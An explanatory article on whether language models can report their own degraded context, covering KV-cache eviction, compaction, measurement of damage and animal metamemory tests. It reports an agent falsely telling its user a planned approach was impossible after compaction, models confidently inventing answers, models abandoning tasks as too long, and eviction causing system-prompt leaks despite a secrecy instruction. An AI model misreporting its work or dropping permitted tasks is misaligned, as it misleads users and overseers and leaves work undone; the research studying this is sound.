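# Testing whether language models can reliably report their own degraded context

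## What it means for a model to report a degraded context

Large language models work from a limited stretch of text, called the context, and often do worse at a task when that text is long, cluttered or partly missing. Some models comment on this, for instance by writing that they have lost track of the conversation or are running out of room. Such comments are self-reports, a term that covers any output about the model's own condition, including a confidence figure. Self-reports could help the people who run these systems, but a true one proves little, since anyone who sees that a conversation has grown very long can guess that the model is doing worse. It is hard to find out whether a report depends on the model's internal condition or only on what any reader can see in the text.

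### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025) puts a typical token at three to four characters, or about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It holds the user's messages, any documents and search results, the model's earlier replies and the reply in progress. *Context windows*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of 1 million tokens. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in the window, so it can no longer use a fact that drops out unless that fact is added again.

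A language model generates a self-report the same way it generates any other text, one token at a time. The model turns each token in the context window into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. These vectors are the model's hidden states, also called activations. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) abbreviate this path as *x* → *h* → *y*, where *x* is the input text, *h* is the hidden states, and *y* is the output text.

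Tokens affect one another through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a key and a value (two more vectors) from every token's hidden state, plus a query for the current token. It then takes a weighted average of the values:

$$y = \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad a_i = e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *q* is the current query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A token whose key closely matches the query contributes a lot to the average. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and some operators delete part of it to save memory, which is called eviction. The model can no longer attend to tokens whose keys and values were deleted, so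 its access to its context can get worse even though the transcript is unchanged.

### Three conditions a report can describe

Context degradation is a drop in how well a model can use its context, compared with how well it does the same task in a short, clean context. A remark like "my context is in bad shape" is vaguer, because it might describe how full the window is, how impaired the model's ability to use the context is, or which content the model can no longer access.

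The software around a model often counts the tokens in its context. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation and an updated count after each tool use, so they can report how full their context is by copying a number. Models do less well without a count. In *Context Language Models* (2026), Shao and colleagues asked three models to estimate the length of their own prompts. On the longer prompts, the estimates clustered around a few figures, such as 6,200 or 10,400 tokens, which the researchers suspect the models had learned from token counts in their training data. Placing a true count partway through the prompt improved the estimates, and it helped more the closer it was to the question.

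A context is degraded when it makes the model perform worse, and no particular token count marks where this begins. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a gradual decline as the context gets longer. Performance also depends on what the context contains. A model may still be able to look up a name when its window is 90% full, yet a mistake in a much emptier window may spoil everything after it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* that a model that solves a problem from a clean start often fails when its own flawed reasoning is included in the input.

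A context can also be degraded because content has been lost from it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which a coding agent settled on a way to do exactly what its user had asked. Before the agent had built anything, the window filled up and the software compacted it, replacing the older history with a summary. The agent then built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from that moment with compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. Compaction had just freed up space, so an accurate report on fullness would have indicated no problem, even though the agent's earlier decision was missing from its context. Woolford and Suzuki observe that an agent that does not know what is missing has little reason to look for it.

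Eviction can hide a loss even more thoroughly. In *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran a thirty-turn conversation in which the user mentioned the office wifi password at turn 21. When they cut the KV cache to 15% of its size and asked for the password, the model invented one with 97.7% confidence.

### Four links from condition to report

For a self-report to be trustworthy evidence of degradation, four things have to hold:

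1. The model's performance has fallen.
2. Something inside the model differs between the impaired and the intact condition.
3. That difference is available at the point where the model forms its answer.
4. The words of the answer depend on the difference, so that a change in it would change the report.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) separates a model's task performance, its sensitivity to an internal change and its ability to report that change, and notes that the three need not go together. A model can also report a problem when its performance is fine.

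An internal difference is probably the easiest requirement to meet. *EchoKV* (2026), a study of eviction, describes how an early omission from the cache changes later hidden states. But such a difference may reveal little about the size of the damage. Xie and Alanwar proved a limit of this sort for eviction rules that select tokens using their keys and scores but not their values. If the deleted tokens' values were all shifted by the same vector *cu*, where *u* has length one, the rule would delete the same tokens and everything it keeps would be identical. Yet the head's output from the full cache would shift by *cu* times the deleted tokens' share of the attention weight. Since *c* can be arbitrarily large, so can the error, and no calculation on the surviving entries can recover it. When Xie and Alanwar shuffled the deleted values in a real model, the true error rose from 0.014 to 0.898,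 but no statistic of the surviving entries changed.

The proof covers one attention head in isolation. In a whole model, those tokens that survive may carry traces of the deleted ones, because the model processed the surviving tokens while the cache was still complete. So the proof does not rule out reports of damage, but it does mean that a model could have evidence that entries are missing and still have no basis for stating how their loss affects its answer.

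A model may fail to report a change in its internal activity even when the change is clearly detectable. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. A simple classifier using the activations of two of the models detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On activations from the last layer before the answer, it made no errors on held-out cases. The information was present where a report would have to form, but the yes-or-no answer did not use it. One model always gave the same answer, but the confidence attached to it dropped somewhat after an alteration, so the form of the report can matter. Ferrara tested artificial changes to activations rather than long or damaged contexts, so the results show that a model can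 fail to report information available to it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

The opposite case, an accurate report that does not depend on the state it describes, is harder to spot. Tang and colleagues trained models to report how active one of their own neurons was. On new text, the reports closely matched the true values. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports for many neurons, especially those in later layers, did not track the new value. The models had learned to use something correlated with the neuron's activity, a fault the researchers call causal bypass. Training on overwritten values fixed much of it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also requires that changing the internal property changes the report, and calls this requirement grounding.

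### Monitoring and cue-reading

Suppose a user pastes 150,000 tokens of filler into a model's context and asks how well it is working. The model replies that it may be losing track of earlier material, and a test confirms that it misses facts it finds easily in a short context. This accurate report could come from some internal sign of the fault, but it could equally come from training, if the model has learned that people say this sort of thing about very long documents. Both explanations predict the same reply, because the length of the text causes the impairment and is also a cue from which the model could infer it.

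A surface cue is information in the visible text, such as its length or an obvious error in an earlier reply, from which an onlooker could guess that the model is impaired. A model can produce the right report by cue-reading, which uses only surface cues, or by monitoring, which uses an internal signal that varies with the model's own condition. Psychologists encountered this ambiguity before language models existed, in monkeys that decline memory tests.

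Monitoring and cue-reading both use hidden states, because everything a model does runs through them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, which a model does from its hidden states but which nobody regards as introspection. Monitoring and cue-reading differ in which changes affect the report. If an experimenter damages the KV cache and leaves the text alone, a report based on monitoring should change, even before the model has written anything that reveals the damage, while a report based on cue-reading should stay the same. If the experimenter instead lengthens the text in a way that does no harm, only the report based on cue-reading should indicate more degradation.

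Language models can report on themselves by reading cues in the visible text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. A model had appeared able to identify its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. But when told to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and after a "factual" sentence it generally reported a low one. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately, so the self-report involved no privileged access, which is a model's ability to report something about itself that cannot be worked out from the visible text. Aoki and colleagues compare privileged access to knowing one's own hunger, which a person feels directly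 but others have to infer from the person's facial expression or words.

For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense also requires an internal representation of the model's other representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable, but they would not count it as introspection. It would count as monitoring as defined above, and this weaker standard seems the right one for someone deciding whether to act on a warning. Metacognition is the usual umbrella term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, but the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what it means for language models.

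### Why the difference matters for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. On a long task it eventually has to finish with what it has, summarise its history, or pass work to another agent with a fresh context window. In most systems the software triggers a summary when the token count crosses a threshold and, as *CTXAgent* (2026) notes, does not consult the model. Developers have begun to let the model decide when to summarise, so its judgement about its own context now affects the task. Li and colleagues show an agent that had verified four facts towards an answer, lost them in a badly timed summary, and then guessed incorrectly.

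Reading visible cues can work well for deciding when to summarise a context. Li and colleagues found that open-weight models could not reliably tell without help when their context was degrading. They then gave the models a short rubric with questions such as whether a sub-task was complete, and required them to quote evidence from the transcript. One model's average accuracy on three search benchmarks was 41.0% when it decided for itself when to summarise and 46.4% with the rubric. The rubric relies only on visible evidence, and it works because a completed sub-task is a good sign that the material behind it can be dropped.

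Other cues are less reliable signs of degradation. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models a live gauge of context use and told them to consider compacting only at 85%. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at about 84% with this instruction and at 29% without it. An instruction about timing presumably does not change how impaired a model is at a given length, so the wording of the prompt seems to have largely determined when the model compacted, although an explicit instruction might also override an internal signal. Compacting early also hurt performance. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than under automatic compaction. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) documents a related false alarm called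 context anxiety, in which models abandon tasks as too long even though they are nowhere near their limits.

Missed alarms are the more worrying failure, because nothing in the transcript prompts anyone to check. The lost wifi password left no visible cue, so an agent that relies on such cues would have carried on. Xie and Alanwar built a signal that did track the damage, though it came from the surrounding software and the model itself reported nothing. The software deleted cache entries at random with known probabilities and estimated the resulting error from the entries that survived. When the estimate was high, the system went back to the full conversation. With the cache at 10% of its size, the system answered 29 of 30 recall questions correctly, compared with 1 of 30 for ordinary eviction.

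## How context degrades, and how to measure the damage from outside

To find out whether a model's report about its context is true, an experimenter needs a second measure of the same condition, one that does not rely on anything the model writes about itself. The most direct measure is how many questions the model gets right. The experimenter asks a set of questions in a short, clean context that contains everything needed to answer them, and then asks the same questions in the context under test. The damage is the drop in accuracy:

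$$D = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 questions correctly when each comes with only the relevant page, and 71 when that page sits among 128,000 tokens of other documents. The damage is the difference, 21 percentage points. Another model might answer 71 correctly both times. It is weaker at the task, but the added documents did not lower its accuracy, so if it reports that its context is fine, the report is correct. An experimenter has to run both versions to distinguish the two models, because they score the same on the long one.

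A self-report concerns one occasion, so it also matters which answers the model lost. The first model may have lost 25 right answers and gained 4 that it had missed in the clean context. *KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2027) pairs runs question by question and counts the right answers that turn wrong. Under four mild forms of KV-cache compression, the average score stayed within 0.3 points of the uncompressed model's, but the share of right answers that turned wrong ranged from 0.8% to 2.0%. A single wrong answer can also be bad luck, since models usually sample tokens at random. A question that the model gets right in 8 of 8 clean runs and 2 of 8 test runs is a much safer example of damage.

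Both runs need the same settings and an output limit high enough to finish the answer. In a counting task from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Qwen model with 100,000 tokens of context was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered directly, and 14 times out of 30 when it reasoned in writing first. Of the 16 failures with written reasoning, 12 reached the output limit. A higher limit might have let some of those 12 succeed, but nine of them were repeating phrases, which may itself be a sign of damage.

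### Length alone

Extra text can reduce accuracy even if it is irrelevant. An attention head divides each token's raw weight by the sum of all tokens' raw weights, so every added token leaves less attention for the rest. A token with a raw weight of 50 gets half the attention when it competes with 1,000 tokens of weight 0.05 each, but only about 1% when it competes with 100,000 of them. A model can counteract this dilution if the relevant key matches the query strongly enough, and it is unclear how much dilution contributes to the loss of accuracy. Trouble finding the relevant passage probably doesn't explain all of the loss either. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which accuracy fell with length even under perfect retrieval, which suggests that models also have trouble processing the text.

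Roig (2026) used more than 172 billion tokens to test how well 35 open-weight models answer questions about documents in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer that was unlikely to be in a model's training data. Some questions needed one document, and others needed facts from several. A third group asked about things the documents never mentioned, to catch invented answers. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. All 35 models were tested at a context length of 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000.

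Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median loss was 10.4 percentage points, but models differed greatly. The table gives the overall accuracy of 13 models, each at its best temperature for each length.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | Points lost, 32K to 128K | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 3.2 | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | 5.0 | not tested |
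| MiniMax M2 | 95.3% | 89.3% | 6.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 6.0 | 82.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 7.5 | 37.7% |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4% | 87.4% | 10.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 10.3 | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 11.2 | 71.7% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.5% | 72.0% | 20.5 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 22.6 | 61.6% |
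| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8% | 58.3% | 26.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | 28.3 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8% | 28.6% | −3.8 | not tested |

Llama 3.2 1B was the only model of the 26 to improve, but it scored so poorly at both lengths that Roig attributes the change to noise. For most models, invented answers became more common as the context grew. GLM 4.6 made up an answer to 7.0% of the questions about non-existent things at 32,000 tokens, and to 71.6% of them at 200,000. Some models also began to get stuck in endless loops at the longer lengths, and these loops were usually most common at temperature zero. Loops are easy to spot in the output, but an invented answer can look just like a correct one.

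These losses do not isolate context degradation, because a longer collection contains more documents and some questions therefore take more work to answer. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combine documents. Part of the second drop may come from having more to count or compare. A strict paired test keeps the question and its evidence the same and adds only material that the answer does not depend on.

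### Where the needed passage sits

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that language models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long context than when it is near the beginning or end. Newer models show the same pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) identified where the sentence answering each question appeared in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model restricted to choosing among fixed options, were all least accurate when that sentence was near the middle.

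Attention heads tend to put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text, which researchers call attention sinks, and on the most recent ones. This is likely one reason models use evidence better when it is near the start or end of the context, although accuracy curves alone cannot confirm it. Measurements of damage therefore need to account for sentence order, since two contexts with the same sentences and the same number of tokens can differ in damage if the order differs.

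### What frontier models still lose

The best models now retrieve information from long contexts almost as well as from short ones. In MRCR v2, a common test, eight very similar requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. In contexts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for Astra. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in his own *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing".

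Models have done less well on tasks that require work on the whole context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates recall, which means finding an answer stated in the text, from state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out the result of a long series of changes, such as which cup a ball is under after many swaps. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's past games. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other frontier models in the study scored close to the maximum on the recall tests. On swapping cups, counting coins and following a market's order book, they often did no better than a naive baseline, and sometimes did worse.

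As with Roig's multi-document questions, state tracking gets harder as the text gets longer, because there are more swaps to follow. Pattern learning should get easier, because there are more examples to learn from. Yen and colleagues found that performance on pattern learning improved in some cases at moderate lengths but declined at long ones, which is better evidence that the models were using their context less well. The study's implications for agents in late 2026 are limited because the researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra. They also told the models not to rely on code for state tracking, although an agent could often write a short program to do the bookkeeping.

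Other results fit the same division. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a standard long-context test, but not OOLONG-synth, which requires totals over many small classification tasks. In GraphWalks, a model must trace connections in a network from a long list of them. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on one version of this test at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, according to agentpedia.codes, a secondary source that draws on Anthropic's system card.

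### Distraction, contradiction and long conversations

Some added text does more harm than filler because it resembles the answer or conflicts with it. In 2025 Chroma, a database company, published *Context Rot*, a report on long inputs, and its title became a common name for context degradation in general. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) cites the report as finding that irrelevant information tends to distract even state-of-the-art models.

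Outright contradictions are easy to create on purpose. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason through a problem, inserted a false statement of the answer into that reasoning, and let the model finish. The model stuck to its original answer 92.8% of the time on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but only 71.3% of the time on questions that required finding facts in a 32,000-token text. The false statement may have done less harm in mathematics because the model can recheck a calculation against its other steps.

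In a conversation, much of the distracting material comes from the model's own earlier replies. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors that spread from these replies into later ones. In one of their examples, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP, then wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the context.

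Huang and colleagues also compared full histories with shortened ones in real conversations, using GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to better answers than keeping the replies in full. About 36% of the users' later messages could stand alone, which helps explain why so much of the history could be cut. Deleting all of it, however, made the answers substantially worse.

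Laban and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues summarise, came closer to the paired measure. They took mathematics problems that fit in one message and revealed the details over several turns. All 15 models they tested did substantially worse. They attributed this mainly to models guessing at the missing details and attempting a final solution too early. Both versions contained the same information, so the single message serves as the clean context.

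### Damage to the KV cache

Developers test KV-cache compression mostly on single tasks, where it often appears to do little harm. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts that contained several instructions. The instructions came from a benchmark and were of a kind that a program can check, such as writing the reply in a particular language. As the methods deleted more of the cache, some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. The model ignored the lost instruction without saying so and continued to follow the rest.

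Their main example is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It contained an order to keep the instructions secret, followed by a directive about how to answer. At moderate compression the models still followed the directive well, but revealed the prompt when a user asked for it, because eviction had removed more of the entries for the secrecy order than for the directive. At very high compression the leaks became less common, because the models had by then lost the text they would have revealed. When Chen and colleagues put the directive first, the directive degraded quickly instead. Forcing the eviction method to delete a similar share of each instruction reduced the leaks, and the models still followed the directive almost as well.

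A test of the directive alone would have detected almost no damage in this case. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which abilities count and test each one. If a model reports "I am following your instructions" after such a loss, the report is true of only one of the two instructions.

A model that has lost part of its context can still answer correctly but give a faulty justification. Ai and colleagues let a model reason with its full cache, then cut the part of the cache that held this reasoning to 256 tokens and had the model write out its answer and justification. The reasoning text was the same for every compression method. A second language model judged whether each justification was sound, and a human auditor agreed with it on 94.6% of a sample of 400 outputs. With the full cache, Qwen3-8B solved 67.4% of the AIME problems, and 4.3% of its correct answers had faulty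 justifications. Under an eviction method called SnapKV, it solved 50.0%, and 65.5% of its correct answers had faulty justifications.

On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, accuracy did not reveal the damage. The model scored 57.7% with the full cache and 57.9% under a method called LagKV, but the share of correct answers with a faulty justification rose from 42.3% to 90.2%. The model retained enough of its reasoning to reach the answer but not enough to justify it. Answers to the retrieval questions depended on exact passages, so the model could not recover them in the same way, and eight of the ten eviction methods cut accuracy from 78.9% to less than 36%. The failures seem to depend on losing entries rather than on saving memory in general, since a method that kept every entry at lower precision did far less harm to the reasoning on AIME.

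Qiu and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures in 12,520 cases where compression had turned a right answer wrong. In 63.2% of them, the typical attention head had lost some or most of the evidence for the answer. In a much smaller group, the evidence was still available, but the model gave it less than half the attention it had received before compression. In 96 of these cases, the researchers quadrupled the evidence tokens' attention weights before normalization, which corrected 28 answers. The same boost to an equal number of irrelevant tokens corrected six, so part of the problem was access to the evidence. Most of the 96 answers stayed wrong, which leaves much of the mechanism unexplained.

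### Comparing next-token distributions

Accuracy registers damage only when an answer changes. An experimenter who alters the cache and keeps the text the same can use a finer measure: the change in the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* with the full cache and *q*(*w*) is its probability with the altered one, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

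$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the full cache gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9 and "Friday" 0.1. If deleting some entries changes these figures to 0.6 and 0.4, the most likely answer is still "Tuesday", so accuracy is unchanged, but the divergence is 0.23. If they change to 0.4 and 0.6, the most likely answer becomes "Friday" and the divergence is 0.55.

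Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* that the divergence over a whole continuation equals the divergence at the next token plus the expected divergence over everything after it. Neither part can be negative, so the next-token figure is a lower bound on the total. The second part depends on text the model has not yet written, and a small initial change may grow as the reply continues.

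The measure tracks failures fairly well. Qiu and colleagues compared runs where compression made a right answer wrong with runs where the answer stayed right. They calculated the divergence over the tokens of the correct answer, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher value than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

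A divergence shows that the model's predictions have changed, but not whether they are worse, since correcting a wrong answer also produces one. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that rotating the cached keys of GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, produced a divergence of 0.57 and cut the accuracy of its top prediction by 16.7%. Setting cached keys to zero in LLaMA-2 7B made its predictions more confident and left its accuracy unchanged. A divergence is also hard to interpret when the text itself differs, because a long document may change the wording of a reply without making it worse. Paired accuracy is therefore the better measure for changes to the text, though an experimenter can use both measures for changes to the cache.

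### Why length is a poor stand-in for damage

Damage tends to grow with context length, so counting tokens gives a rough estimate of it and takes much less compute than running every question twice. But the relation is loose and sometimes reverses. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, a Gemma model had to count 20 records scattered through a text. It was right in none of 30 attempts at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000 and none at 15,000, and the researchers could not identify the cause of the rise. Scores at shorter lengths can also fail to predict scores at longer ones. In Roig's study, GLM 4.7's score fell less than any other strong model's between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then fell another 26 points by 200,000.

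The share of the cache that an operator deletes is no more reliable a guide to the damage. On a 16,000-token version of RULER, Qwen3-8B scored 79.5 with its full cache. When Hwang and colleagues removed 90% of the entries, it scored 37.1 if SnapKV chose which to remove and 56.7 if their own method did. Even two methods with similar average scores can break different questions. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, SnapKV averaged 84.8 and a method called TOVA averaged 85.7, but in 11 of 12 comparisons, the questions that both methods broke made up less than 40% of those that at least one broke.

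If a test of self-report used context length as its measure of damage, a model could pass by reporting more trouble in longer contexts, without detecting the damage itself. The experimenter therefore needs contexts of equal length with different amounts of damage, and can find them only by measuring the damage directly.

Those measurements do not carry over from one task to another, or from one version of a model to the next. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that retrieval, aggregation and chained reasoning can each fail at a different length, so a model that passes a recall test at 512,000 tokens may already be impaired at the task it is doing. On MRCR v2 at 1 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, was better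 at software engineering but scored 32.2% on this test, according to the technology site allthings.how.

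## How animals are tested for knowing what they remember

A test score shows how much an animal remembers, just as accuracy does for a language model, but an animal can't say when it doesn't remember something. Psychologists therefore give it an action that can stand in for saying so. The most common is a decline option, which lets the animal skip a test for a small but guaranteed reward. If it skips the tests it would have failed and takes the ones it would have passed, its choices give an observer much the same information as a spoken report. However, Brown, Basile and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys* that these tasks make it hard to separate monitoring a memory from controlling behaviour, because the animal reports on its memory only by acting on it.

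### From perception to memory

In 1995 Smith and colleagues taught a bottlenosed dolphin to classify tones as high or low, and gave it a third response for when it was uncertain. The dolphin used this response mostly for tones near the boundary between high and low. Shields, Smith and Washburn got a similar result with rhesus monkeys in 1997. Their monkeys used a joystick to show whether two areas of a screen had the same density of pixels, and could move the cursor to a star instead of answering.

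In tasks like these, the difficulty lies in the stimulus, so an animal could learn to skip tones of a certain pitch because they rarely earn a reward, without any sense of its own uncertainty. In a memory test, the difficulty of the same picture can change from trial to trial, depending on whether the animal still remembers it. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys* (Templer, 2009) describes a 1998 study in which Smith and colleagues turned to memory. Monkeys saw a list of images one at a time and then judged whether a further image had been on it. They declined most often when the image came from the middle of the list, where memory is usually worst. They were also more accurate when they could decline than when they had to answer.

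### Hampton's experiment

Many later studies build on Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), which itself built on work with pigeons by Inman and Shettleworth. Each trial went as follows:

1. A sample picture appeared on a touchscreen and the monkey studied it.
2. The picture disappeared for a delay, long enough for the monkey to forget it on some trials.
3. On two thirds of trials, the monkey chose between two icons. One started the test, and the other skipped it and earned a guaranteed but less preferred food. On the remaining third, the monkey had to take the test.
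4. In the test, four pictures appeared, and the monkey earned a preferred food by touching the one that matched the sample.

The rewards make declining worthwhile only when memory is poor. If a correct answer earns *R*, declining earns *r*, and the animal has a probability *p* of being right, it does best to take the test when

$$pR > r$$

A monkey that has forgotten the sample can only guess among four pictures, so *p* is 0.25. Templer later used two raisins as the large reward and one as the small one, and calculated that a guess then earns half a raisin on average, half as much as declining. With these rewards, a monkey should take the test whenever it is more likely than not to be right. To do that, it needs some way to tell which trials those are.

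The forced trials provide a baseline. Suppose a monkey remembers the sample on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest. If it has to take every test, it gets 70% right, because it also guesses correctly on a quarter of the other 40%. If it declines tests at random, it still gets about 70% of the remaining tests right. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten the sample, it gets 100% of them right. Hampton's monkeys were significantly more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the forced ones, so they must have been skipping tests they were more likely to fail.

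Hampton's monkeys also made their choice before seeing the four test pictures, so they could not base it on features of those pictures, such as whether two looked alike. Choosing early also rules out an explanation that Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, call response competition. When the decline option appears alongside the possible answers, an animal with a weak memory may have little motivation to pick any answer and so decline by default. Hampton's monkeys could not have declined for this reason, because they had no answers to pick from when they chose.

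The monkeys might also have used events during the delay as cues. A noise, for example, might distract a monkey into forgetting the sample. After enough failures, the monkey could learn to decline the test whenever it had heard a noise. It would then be more accurate on tests it chose than on forced ones, even if it had no access to its own memory. Grooming or a change in motivation could serve as a cue in the same way. Hampton tested this by unpredictably mixing in probe trials that were the same as the others except that no sample appeared. Noises and grooming should be no more common on these trials, so a monkey that relied on them would decline at its usual rate. The monkeys declined significantly more often, which suggests that they were responding to the absence of a memory.

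Hampton also varied the length of the delay. The monkeys rarely declined after short delays and declined more often after long ones. A monkey that had only learned to skip tests after a long wait would show the same pattern, but it would skip tests it could pass along with those it would fail, so it would do no better on the tests it took than on forced tests at the same delay. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, matching became less accurate as the delay grew, but Hampton's monkeys still performed well at long delays when they could decline, which a rule based on waiting time does not predict.

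### Transfer to new conditions

Monkeys usually need a lot of training before they use a decline option well, which gives them time to learn habits that work only in one set-up. Experimenters can guard against this by keeping the training short and then changing the conditions. Templer did both in experiments whose design Templer and Hampton published in 2012.

Six rhesus monkeys watched an experimenter hide two raisins under one of four identical cups. A barrier then blocked their view for 6 to 48 seconds. Templer adjusted this delay for each monkey so that it sometimes remembered and sometimes forgot. When the tray came within reach, the monkey could lift a cup or decline the test by sliding open a small panel that always hid one raisin. The experimenter wore a darkened face shield so that the monkeys could not get the answer from the experimenter's eyes. Unlike Hampton's monkeys, these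 monkeys had the possible answers and the decline option in front of them at the same time.

The monkeys were right on 80% of the tests they chose to take and 61% of those they were forced to take. Templer sorted the trials by cup and found an explanation for this difference other than memory monitoring. The monkeys did better when the raisins were under one of the two nearer cups, and they declined the test more often when the raisins were under one of the two farther cups. Within each pair of cups, accuracy on chosen and forced tests did not differ significantly. A monkey could have gained most of the advantage by declining the test whenever the raisins went under a far cup, a decision it could make while watching the experimenter hide them.

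Templer's next experiment removed the location cue. On a third of trials the barrier stayed up and the experimenter hid nothing, so the monkeys had no location to remember or to base a rule on. They declined 96% of these tests, compared with 31% of ordinary ones. The difference was significant in the first session. Two monkeys never took a test on these trials, so they could not have learned to decline by finding the cups empty.

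Templer then mixed delays of 3 and 96 seconds with each monkey's usual delay. On forced tests, the monkeys were right 92% of the time after 3 seconds and 29% of the time after 96 seconds, barely better than guessing. They declined less than 1% of tests at the short delay and 91% at the long one. As in Hampton's experiment, the monkeys' accuracy on the long-delay tests they chose to take is more informative than how often they declined, but there is little data because no monkey accepted more than ten of the 80 long-delay tests it could decline. Two monkeys were significantly more accurate on the tests they accepted than on forced tests, but one of them had accepted only one test.

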